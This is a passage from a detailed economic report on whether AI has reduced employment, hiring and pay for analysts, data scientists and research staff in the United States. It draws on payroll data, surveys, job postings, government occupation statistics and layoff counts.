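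The dates make it unlikely that AI started the decline. They are weaker evidence about why it continued, because the data on job advertisements end in August 2025 and the data on unemployment claims end in October 2025, while the ADP gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026. The unemployment claims and the payroll data are also compatible, because claims can level off while the number of young workers keeps falling if employers dismiss no more people than before but hire fewer graduates.

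### Degrees, remote work and national surveys

Controlling for education changes the ADP result the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank from 17.9 to 9.1 points and was only weakly significant.

If something other than AI has hurt new graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI is hurting graduates because it can do the kind of work that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

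Education can't fully explain why exposed young workers fell behind, because they also did so in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree. But in occupations where more than 70 percent have one, which include many research and data jobs, young people's employment declined overall and exposure made little difference. This gives some reason to think that young analysts face a weak market for graduates in general, although this group contains no jobs from the least exposed fifth for comparison.

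Remote work is another possible cause, since managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. Accounting for remote work reduced their own estimate from 17.9 points to 15.2.

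It is also unclear how well ADP's customers represent the country. The sample contains too many large firms, and the study leaves out firms that opened or closed because it follows the same firms throughout. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey covers the whole population, but the data available for comparison end in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, a gap too small to rule out chance.

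The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 points in the survey. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs were 7.4 points behind in the ADP data but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey answers explain part of this disagreement. The ADP data are therefore probably a better guide for analysts at banks and consulting firms than for those at universities, hospitals and government agencies.

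Other records broadly support the finding that hiring of young people has fallen. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a Census Bureau study by Tucker found similar patterns by age and industry in government data on employers. SIEPR cites studies that found negative effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

### Has unemployment risen?

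Anthropic studied unemployment because the people who would suffer most from layoffs are those who want a job and can't find one. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed workers has risen very slightly relative to those with none, but the difference is not statistically significant.

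The test can detect a relative increase in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would pick up a white-collar equivalent of the 2007 to 2009 recession, with unemployment among exposed workers doubling from 3 to 6 percent, but it could miss slower losses. If exposed occupations lost a quarter of their jobs over ten years, half of them through dismissals, employers would dismiss about 1.4 percent of workers in those occupations each year. If those people took six months to find new work, unemployment would be only 0.7 points higher at any time. An occupation could therefore be on course to meet the working threshold for mass layoffs without the survey showing it.

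Young people who never got a first job are even harder to find in these data, because the survey records no previous occupation for them. Anthropic therefore measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The share starting a job in an unexposed occupation stayed stable at about 2 percent. The share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point beginning in 2024, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent below its 2022 level.

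That 14 percent fall is barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall among workers over 25. The young people affected might have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to university. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected reversed labels on the chart in March 2026, so some early readers may have read the result backwards.

Most other studies based on American household surveys have found little effect:

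- Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, according to Brookings.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in its 14 October 2026 update, which EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.
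- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, when AI use at work might first have been common enough to affect new graduates. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when the definition included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

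*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that pay rose in exposed occupations, with little or no change in unemployment. It also describes two studies with conflicting results. Dominski and Lee linked rising exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours, while Johnston and Makridis found that exposed industries gained jobs and raised pay, especially for young and highly educated workers. The studies differ in how they measure exposure and in whether they compare occupations or industries, and both choices can change the result.

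Small samples are a problem for many of these studies. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Current Population Survey, the figures for young workers in particular occupations were too erratic to be very useful. The survey results are good evidence against a sudden, large rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but weak evidence against a gradual fall in the hiring of young analysts.

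### Linked records from Denmark

Denmark has some of the best data, because researchers can link what workers report about their AI use to official records of their jobs and pay. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Humlum and Vestergaard did this for workers in 11 occupations and found no effect on earnings or hours, and that workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as others. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the fall was not linked to employers' use of AI.

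Comparing users with non-users is a more direct test than relying on exposure scores. A second round of the Danish study, which Frank and colleagues describe, found that almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, and there was still no measurable effect on earnings. But Danish employers may respond differently from American ones. Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet, and this kind of comparison would miss that.

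### Companies that adopt AI

Some researchers compare companies that use AI with companies that don't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters by their advertisements for specialised generative AI jobs, and found that junior employment at these firms had fallen behind since 2023. Frank and colleagues, who report this finding, point out that junior employment across all the firms had already stopped keeping up with senior employment in mid-2022. They also cite other research that found no reduction in hiring in the firms and industries that use AI most.

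The main difficulty in measuring AI's effect on employment is that companies choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may adopt AI because it has money for new software and more work than its staff can handle. If adopters then hire more people than other companies do, AI may have caused none of the difference. A struggling company may also buy AI to cut costs it would have cut anyway, which can make AI look responsible for job losses it didn't cause. Hampole and colleagues found a way around this problem, but their data mostly predate generative AI.

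Companies that adopt AI can also take business from their competitors. Suppose two market research companies have 100 analysts each. One adopts AI, lowers its prices and grows to 110 analysts, while the other loses clients and shrinks to 80. Someone comparing the two might conclude that AI creates jobs, even though their combined number of analysts has fallen from 200 to 190.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that adopted AI with other firms, because ADP removes information that identifies its clients. Frank and colleagues think researchers cannot settle the dispute over young workers until they can link workers' records to their employers' actual use of AI.

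### How many white-collar jobs are missing?

Another approach projects past job growth forward instead of using a comparison group. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. It had about 31.9 million of these jobs instead of 33.4 million, a shortfall of 4.5 percent (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

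The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The researchers add that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may also have contributed.

Levanon had earlier estimated twice as many in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He counted everyone employed in finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services, whatever their occupation. Employment in these industries grew 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. By early 2026, it was about 3 million jobs, or 8 percent, below the level it would have reached at that rate.

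Levanon's group of jobs is somewhat larger, but that explains little of the difference. His figures imply an expected level of about 37.5 million jobs, and a 4.5 percent shortfall in a group that size would be 1.7 million. The choice of period probably matters more. The years from 2005 to 2019 include the deep recession that began in 2007, while the economy expanded throughout 2015 to 2019, so a forecast based only on the later period is likely to be higher.

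Small changes in the assumed growth rate make a large difference after six years. Levanon's figures imply about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in February 2026. With other growth rates, the shortfall would be:

| Assumed growth without AI, % a year | Expected jobs, February 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Levanon's trend) | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5 | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
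| 1.0 | 35.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.5 | 34.4 million | none |

Levanon gives two reasons to take the gap seriously. Employment had almost returned to the old trend by late 2022 but then fell further and further behind, whereas a temporary disturbance should have faded. The information industry, which includes much of the technology sector, also accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs, so a correction after over-hiring by technology companies can't fully explain the gap. Neither reason shows that AI is the cause. An unsustainable hiring boom may be the only reason employment came close to the trend in 2022, and higher interest rates affected banks and consulting firms too.

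Far fewer jobs have disappeared. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The decline is about 2 percent in three and a half years, less than the share of analysts, statisticians or scientists who normally leave their occupation in one year.

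## Jobs, vacancies and pay in research and data occupations

Analysts, statisticians and scientists are a small part of the white-collar workforce, so averages over all jobs exposed to AI mostly reflect other workers, such as programmers and customer service staff. Most research and data occupations have grown. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of data scientists in the United States more than doubled, and the number of market research and financial analysts grew more than twice as fast as total employment. Vacancies, however, have fallen. In mid-2026 employers were advertising roughly 30 percent fewer data analysis jobs than before the pandemic.

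### Which occupations grew and which shrank

Twice a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. The table compares its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2022), which covers May 2021, with *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025. Half the workers in an occupation earn more than the median and half earn less. The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation.

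| Occupation | Jobs, May 2021 | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in jobs | Median hourly pay, 2021 | Median hourly pay, 2025 | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 105,980 | 262,440 | +148% | $48.52 | $57.80 | +19% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 291,880 | 361,980 | +24% | $44.03 | $49.40 | +12% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 727,540 | 899,580 | +24% | $30.73 | $37.87 | +23% |
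| Economists | 15,640 | 17,790 | +14% | $50.79 | $59.96 | +18% |
| Operations research analysts | 98,700 | 108,510 | +10% | $39.59 | $42.76 | +8% |
| Survey researchers | 8,850 | 8,290 | −6% | $28.72 | $33.40 | +16% |
| Statisticians | 31,370 | 29,030 | −7% | $45.95 | $50.79 | +11% |
| Data entry keyers | 147,170 | 127,080 | −14% | $17.13 | $19.88 | +16% |
| All occupations | 140.9 million | 155.5 million | +10% | $22.00 | $24.51 | +11% |

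Together the eight occupations grew by 27 percent, from 1.43 million jobs to 1.81 million. The three that shrank lost 23,000 jobs, nearly all of them in data entry. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so its counts differ from those the bureau uses for its projections.

Data entry keyers are the closest to losing a quarter of their jobs in ten years. Their employment fell by 3.6 percent a year, which would add up to 31 percent over a decade. But employers could cut jobs at that rate without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Even economists, who have the lowest separation rate of the occupations compared earlier, leave at 5.2 percent a year.

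Exposure to AI doesn't predict these changes well. Data entry keyers and market research analysts have almost the same observed exposure on Anthropic's measure, yet the number of data entry jobs fell by 14 percent while the number of market research analyst jobs grew by 24 percent. This difference fits Imas's argument that jobs with few distinct tasks are most at risk, but it also fits a decline in clerical work that began long before generative AI.

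Pay data show no clear pattern either. In most of the eight occupations, median pay rose faster than it did across all jobs. Mean pay, which high earners affect more, rose by 20 percent across all jobs but only 17 percent for data scientists, 13 percent for financial analysts and 4 percent for operations research analysts. Only survey researchers and data entry keyers saw mean pay rise at least as fast as it did across all jobs, and both occupations were shrinking.

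### Why the counts may look too good

Each year's figure combines six half-yearly rounds of the survey. The rounds behind the May 2021 figure ended that month, and those behind the May 2025 figure began in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 falls mostly between these two sets of rounds. The table could therefore show a rise for an occupation that grew a lot during the boom and has shrunk ever since.

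Combining the rounds also hides sudden changes. Suppose employers had dismissed a quarter of all financial analysts in early 2025. Only the last of the six rounds would have recorded the drop, so if each round counted equally, the published number would have fallen by about 4 percent.

The monthly household survey shows a fall sooner than the employer survey, but its samples for single occupations are small. In *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, the number of men working full time as market research analysts or marketing specialists rose from 135,000 in 2021 to 164,000 in 2023. It then fell to 145,000 in 2025, 12 percent below the peak. A swing of that size in one small group could be chance, but it would also be expected if the boom had ended and the employer survey did not yet show it.

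#### Changes in classification

The figures for data scientists are hard to trace back before 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted them together with some other mathematical workers, 30,810 people in all. Two years later the same groups had 109,950 people. The increase probably reflects the bureau's switch to a new list of occupations, since employers are unlikely to have hired that many data scientists during a pandemic. The 2021 figures were the first based entirely on the new list, and the bureau also introduced a new estimation method that year. Financial analysts also shared a category with other finance specialists in 2019, so their growth can't be measured from that year either.

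Employers may have continued after 2021 to give the title of data scientist to people who already did similar work, but this relabelling probably doesn't explain most of the growth. The number of jobs for statisticians, database administrators and computer programmers fell by a combined total of about 79,000 between 2021 and 2025. If all of those jobs had become data science jobs, they would account for about half of the 156,000 that data science gained. Some data scientists may also have come from occupations that were growing, where new jobs would hide the loss in the overall count.

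Changes in job titles could greatly affect the count of statisticians. It fell from 39,090 in 2019 to 31,370 in 2021 and 29,030 in 2025, so about three-quarters of the fall came before ChatGPT was released. If an employer starts calling a statistician a data scientist and describes her work that way to the bureau, she is counted as a data scientist even though her job is the same.

#### Small occupations

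The fall in the number of survey researchers may not be real. In 2019 the bureau put the typical sampling error for this count at 5.4 percent, almost as large as the 6 percent fall in the next four-year comparison. The sampling error for statisticians was only 2.2 percent, so their decline is less likely to be due to chance.

### Fewer advertisements

Job advertisements are more up to date than the employment counts. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reported that data and analytics postings on the job site Indeed fell by 13 percent in the year to the end of October 2025. In June 2026 the Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, listed data analysis, marketing and software development among the fields where postings had fallen by roughly 30 percent or more since February 2020. Postings for all jobs were 1 percent above their February 2020 level, so the decline is specific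 to certain fields.

Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, blames the fall in technology hiring partly on companies hiring too many people after the pandemic. She told CIO Dive that AI "didn't cause the bust" but might be slowing the recovery.

Employers want AI skills in the people they still hire. By December 2025, 45 percent of data and analytics postings mentioned AI, the highest share of any field the Indeed Hiring Lab analysed. The share was at least 20 percent in scientific research and development and about 15 percent in marketing. However, the 45 percent overstates demand for generative AI skills, because Indeed's list of AI terms includes "data science" and "machine learning", which data scientists used long before ChatGPT. A posting for a data scientist can therefore count as mentioning AI even if the job doesn't involve language models.

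#### Why fewer postings need not mean fewer jobs

Employers advertise mainly to replace people who leave, so vacancies fall when fewer people leave. Suppose a city has 1,000 market research analysts and 83 of them leave the occupation in a normal year, in line with the national separation rate. Employers have to hire 83 people to keep the number steady. If jobs elsewhere become scarce and only 58 analysts leave, employers need only 58 replacements, so vacancies fall by 30 percent even though nobody has lost a job.

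If 83 people still leave and employers hire only 58, the city loses 25 analysts, or 2.5 percent, in the first year. At that rate, 22 percent of the jobs would be gone after ten years. The same fall in advertisements could therefore occur in a stable occupation or in one that is shrinking quickly through attrition.

Conditions in mid-2026 were closer to the stable case, at least across the whole economy. The Indeed Hiring Lab described workers as clinging to their jobs, with the monthly quit rate at or below 2 percent for almost a year. Hiring was near its level of 11 years earlier, although the labour force had grown by nearly 13 million people. Layoffs were low, which kept employment growing. It is not known whether analysts were quitting as rarely as other workers, and how worrying the 30 percent fall is depends largely on that.

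Indeed's index counts the advertisements open on a given day, so it can fall when employers fill jobs faster, even if they hire just as many people. For example, if plentiful applicants let employers fill a post in four weeks instead of six, a third fewer advertisements are open at any moment. This effect is probably small across all jobs, because Indeed's count of advertisements no more than a week old has followed much the same path as the total. It could be larger in data science, where Indeed economist Cory Stahle thinks training programmes have produced more qualified people than employers want.

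Raw counts of vacancies are even less reliable, and they are less informative than the trend on a single site. Buntz (2025), in *Here's what the 2025 R&D job market actually looks like*, found more than 200,000 data scientist jobs on LinkedIn in late November 2025 and a little over 14,000 on Indeed. The LinkedIn figure equals three-quarters of the number of data scientists employed in the country. It presumably includes duplicates and advertisements for other jobs that match the search.

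### Beginners and experienced analysts

An occupation can grow while it becomes harder to enter. Ullrich told CIO Dive that postings for entry-level technology jobs had clearly fallen, and that postings with "analyst" or "developer" in the title had fallen more than others. The drop in those titles may also reflect fewer entry-level openings, but the titles are a poor guide to seniority because an analyst may have one year's experience or fifteen.

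The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a monthly dashboard of employment by age, based on the ADP payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. It has separate charts for software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. Of these, software developers are the most similar to data scientists, because both spend much of their time writing code. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen slightly among those a little older, and grown in the other age groups. Among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI, employment trends have differed little by age.

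Young data scientists may well have had the same experience as young developers, but there are reasons for doubt. Developers were at the centre of the pandemic hiring boom, and afterwards the number of data scientists grew much faster than the number of developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also warns that its charts show a correlation with AI exposure, not a cause. When its researchers adjusted most fully for other influences, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They think the earlier losses probably had other causes.

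Computer programmers may be a better guide to the future of junior analysts. Programmers typically write code to someone else's design, much as a junior analyst writes queries to a senior colleague's instructions. Software developers also decide what the program should do. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of programmers fell by 40 percent, from 152,610 to 92,230, while the number of developers rose by 24 percent, from 1.36 million to 1.69 million. AI can account for only part of the decline in programmers, because their number had already fallen by nearly a quarter between 2019 and 2021, and employers may have retitled many of the remaining programmers as developers.

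#### When pay rises because beginners are missing

A rise in median pay can be a sign that employers have stopped hiring beginners. In a team of nine data scientists where four earn $80,000, one earns $110,000 and four earn $140,000, the median salary is $110,000. If two of the juniors earning $80,000 leave and the company doesn't replace them, the median rises to $140,000, even though nobody has had a raise.

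A change in the mix of junior and senior workers could have contributed to the recent rise in data scientists' pay. Median pay was $112,590 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and $120,230 a year later, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 15-2051.00*, an increase of almost 7 percent. The lowest-paid tenth earned $67,240 or less in 2025 and the highest-paid tenth $199,130 or more, so a modest change in the mix can move the median noticeably. Strong demand for experienced people would also raise the median. Telling these explanations apart requires pay records for the same workers over time.

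#### What company announcements leave out

Layoff totals at large companies reveal little about their data teams. CIO Dive reported that Amazon's cloud business, Intel and Microsoft laid off tens of thousands of workers in 2025 during major changes of strategy, and that technology vendors were citing AI as a key reason for restructuring. A company might dismiss the analysts who prepare its weekly reports and hire machine-learning specialists in the same month, and its layoff total would not show either change. To judge whether AI replaced the analysts, one would need to know the team's headcount before and after, why people left, which jobs the company has advertised since, and whether the team still produces as many reports.

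### Scientists, universities and research assistants

Research jobs have changed less than data jobs, with one large exception. The table uses the same employer survey and includes 2019 figures to show what was happening before generative AI. The bureau changed its method in 2021, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2019 | Jobs, May 2021 | Jobs, May 2025 | Change, 2021 to 2025 |
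|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 127,180 | 108,550 | 172,340 | +59% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 30,780 | 30,840 | 37,200 | +21% |
| Social science research assistants | 35,580 | 28,690 | 30,640 | +7% |
| Chemists | 83,530 | 80,600 | 82,770 | +3% |
| Physicists | 16,730 | 20,020 | 20,430 | +2% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 31,360 | 35,050 | 33,830 | −3% |
| Biological technicians | 79,530 | 76,150 | 69,620 | −9% |

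Employment of social science research assistants, who work at a desk, rose 7 percent, while employment of biological technicians, who handle samples and equipment, fell 9 percent. If AI were already replacing research staff, the assistants should have lost more jobs than the technicians. The assistants' gain is small enough to be a sampling error, and they still have fewer jobs than in 2019, but there is no sign here of the collapse that their exposure to AI might suggest.

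The growth in medical scientists is too large to be sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024) reported 136,620 of them in May 2023, so about 36,000 of the new jobs appeared over the next two years. But like the other 2025 figures, the 2025 figure for medical scientists is based mostly on what employers reported before the cuts to public research funding.

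Universities and other colleges employed 1.37 million teachers in May 2025, a category that includes most professors who do research. That was 2 percent more than in 2021, compared with 10 percent growth for all jobs. Exposure to AI does not explain the differences between subjects. Computer science and mathematics are both highly exposed, but the number of computer science teachers fell by 6 percent while the number of mathematics teachers rose by 8 percent. Universities need people to teach courses however quickly AI can do research, so these figures would be slow to show any effect of AI on research.

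### Funding cuts at the same time as AI

The US government employs many scientists and funds many others through grants. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the executive branch employed 148,200 people in life, physical and social science occupations in 2023, about a tenth of the total. Universities employed 119,480 and research companies 213,600.

In 2025 the Trump administration cut agency staff and grants. Buntz reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost about 1,300 employees, a tenth of its workforce. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, laid off more than 1,000 probationary employees, most of them probably fairly new to their posts, and the Environmental Protection Agency fired 388. Even if all these people had been scientists, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the government's scientific staff.

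The grants probably matter more for employment. Buntz cites a Science News estimate that the administration froze or ended about 5,300 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation in 2025, worth more than $5 billion. In November about 3,800 of them were still frozen or cancelled, with about $3 billion unspent. If half of the unspent money would have gone to staff, at $100,000 a year each including benefits, it would have paid 15,000 people for a year. The country has about 100,000 biological technicians and social science research assistants in total.

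Life-science companies also announced 128 rounds of layoffs in the first half of 2025, 32 percent more than a year earlier, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk was cutting about 9,000 jobs worldwide. Buntz presents these cuts as part of a bad year for science employment and doesn't attribute them to AI.

The agency dismissals are easy to separate from any effect of AI, because the government made the decision and the dates are known. Job losses among grant-funded staff are much harder to separate. Suppose a professor loses a grant in April 2025 and can't renew her research assistant's contract. She starts using Claude to clean the data and code the interviews, and finishes the project without an assistant. Employment records show one fewer junior research job in a highly exposed occupation, shortly after AI became good at the work. The lost grant ended the contract, but AI may be why she never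 advertises the job again.

Funding cuts could also make AI look responsible for job losses outside universities. Scientists who lose their posts can apply for data science jobs, and many have the statistics and coding skills to get them. New graduates then compete with people who have doctorates and ten years' experience. If employers hire the scientists instead, payroll records show fewer young people in an occupation exposed to AI, just as they would if AI had done the beginners' work.

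Comparing job losses across different kinds of staff would help separate the effects of AI from those of funding cuts. A frozen grant threatens technicians who run experiments as much as assistants who analyse the results, but a language model can replace only the assistants. Losses concentrated among desk-based assistants would therefore point towards AI. The May 2025 survey came too early to test this, since only the last of its six rounds took place after the cuts had begun.

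About 1,500 of the 5,300 frozen or cancelled grants had been unfrozen or reinstated by November 2025. If the laboratories with these grants rehire technicians but leave analyst posts empty, a shortage of money will be a poor explanation for those vacancies.

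## Layoffs attributed to AI, and surveys of firms and workers

Payroll records and vacancy counts rarely show why an employer cut a job, but some employers give a reason when they announce layoffs. In the first eleven months of 2026, US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Nobody knows how many of those jobs were in research or data. Most executives in large surveys say AI has not yet changed the size of their workforce but expect small reductions over the next few years.

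### Counting the cuts that employers blame on AI

The figures on layoffs attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it collects layoff announcements and adds up the planned cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

The newest totals for job cuts attributed to AI come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the same totals for all cuts. The table adds some earlier figures for comparison.

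| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Since 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI, two-thirds of them in 2026. AI's share of all announced cuts has grown partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total announced cuts were 41 percent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92 percent after the large reductions of 2025.

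The monthly AI totals swing widely because they depend on a few large announcements. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI among the reasons. According to Blumenfeld, announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. This plan may account for most of the 20,992 cuts that employers attributed to AI in November.

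Procter & Gamble may not have to dismiss that many people. A 20 percent reduction over four years is about 5.4 percent a year, which many employers could achieve by not replacing people who leave. The financial exchange operator CME Group warns that Challenger's count does not distinguish near-term cuts from later ones. The count also includes voluntary buyouts, in which people accept money to leave. Employers also don't always carry out the cuts they announce, as Human Resources Director notes.

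Even if employers carried out all the AI cuts they announced, those cuts would be a small part of ordinary turnover. Employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million workers in a typical month of 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job openings and turnover. The AI cuts announced in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, or 0.8 percent of that. All announced cuts together average 63,000 a month, less than 4 percent, so most American layoffs happen without an announcement that Challenger would count.

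### No figures for analysts or scientists

None of these totals separates out research or data jobs, which is a central gap in the evidence. Challenger sorts the cuts by the employer's industry, not by the worker's occupation. Insurance companies, which are among the largest employers of data scientists, announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, the industry's highest monthly total on record. One of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor. The people affected could be data scientists, claims handlers or sales staff.

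Research and data occupations as a group would meet the working threshold for mass layoffs if employers dismissed more than 12.5 percent of the roughly 2.5 million workers in them within ten years, or about 31,000 a year. At the 2026 pace, employers attribute about 155,000 job cuts a year to AI. To reach the threshold at that pace, about a fifth of those cuts would have to fall on research and data jobs, which make up 1.5 percent of US employment.

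That much concentration is unlikely but possible. Technology companies, which employ many data scientists, announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons from January to November, more than any other industry. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs during the year. But Procter & Gamble's product supply staff mostly make and ship goods, so a plan like the company's would add many layoffs to the AI total but very few of them would be analysts.

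### Why employers may blame AI too often

A company that blames its layoffs on AI rather than over-hiring avoids admitting a mistake and gives investors a reason to expect higher profits. Both explanations can be partly true. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), chief revenue officer Andy Challenger attributes the technology industry's job losses to a rapid move into AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". The firm's system, however, has to count such cuts under one cause or the other.

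Some chief executives reject the AI explanation. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy attributed the company's 2025 cuts to its culture and excess layers of management, and said neither AI nor cost-cutting was the reason. Jassy presumably knows more about the decision than outsiders, but he also needs to keep the remaining staff's goodwill.

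Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Andy Challenger said that the money for some roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A software company might, for instance, dismiss 30 analysts to pay for more computing power, leaving its managers with fewer reports. The analysts would lose their jobs because of AI, but no machine would be doing their work, so the company might want analysts again once its spending on AI slows.

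Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, says in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Green, 2026) that labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Green adds that a plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify which work AI will change.

### Why the count may miss jobs lost to AI

Layoff announcements don't include jobs that employers leave unfilled. Losses through attrition could be much larger than the announced cuts, since employment records show a fall in hiring and little sign of more dismissals.

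Employers may also avoid mentioning AI when they do dismiss people, because customers and staff may resent it. "Restructuring" is a safer word, and the headline of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for November 2025 listed it first among the reasons, ahead of closings and the economy. A company that merges two analytics teams after AI has halved their work could truthfully call this restructuring.

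False attributions inflate the number of layoffs that AI seems to have caused, while the count omits unfilled posts. These errors have opposite effects, but they don't simply cancel out. Challenger's total therefore probably reflects how employers explain their layoffs better than it measures how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### Official layoff notices

The notices that large employers file under the WARN Act are more useful than Challenger's totals for identifying which jobs are cut. Federal regulations generally require the notice to the state to list the affected job titles and the number of workers in each. Researchers could use these lists to count laid-off data scientists and market research analysts, at least in layoffs large enough to require notice. But federal rules don't require employers to explain why they are cutting the jobs.

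Since March 2025, New York has required employers that file a layoff notice to say whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. In the first months, no employer said yes. That could mean that AI had caused no large layoffs in the state, or that employers preferred not to say so on a public form. The answers alone can't show which is true because, like Challenger's count, they rely on employers' own explanations. By contrast, in October 2025 alone, employers across the country attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in announcements that investors would read.

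### Employers that start hiring again

A count of announced cuts also stays the same if an employer later changes its mind, as the payments company Klarna partly did. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive said the focus on costs had lowered quality. Both accounts came from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in promoting first its savings and then its service.

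One company's experience with customer service is weak evidence about analysts. Customers complain quickly when a chatbot gives a bad answer, but managers may not notice for months that a sales forecast is wrong. Employers that cut too many analysts might therefore take longer to notice the mistake and hire replacements.

### What executives report and what they expect

Surveys that ask executives about AI's effect on their total workforce can pick up unfilled posts as well as layoffs. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University each ran the survey in their own country.

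The executives reported how AI had changed employment at their own firm over the past three years and how they expected it to do so over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent. More than 90 percent reported no effect so far. The average reported effect was close to zero, at −0.09 percent in the United States, −0.14 percent in Britain, +0.07 percent in Germany and +0.32 percent in Australia.

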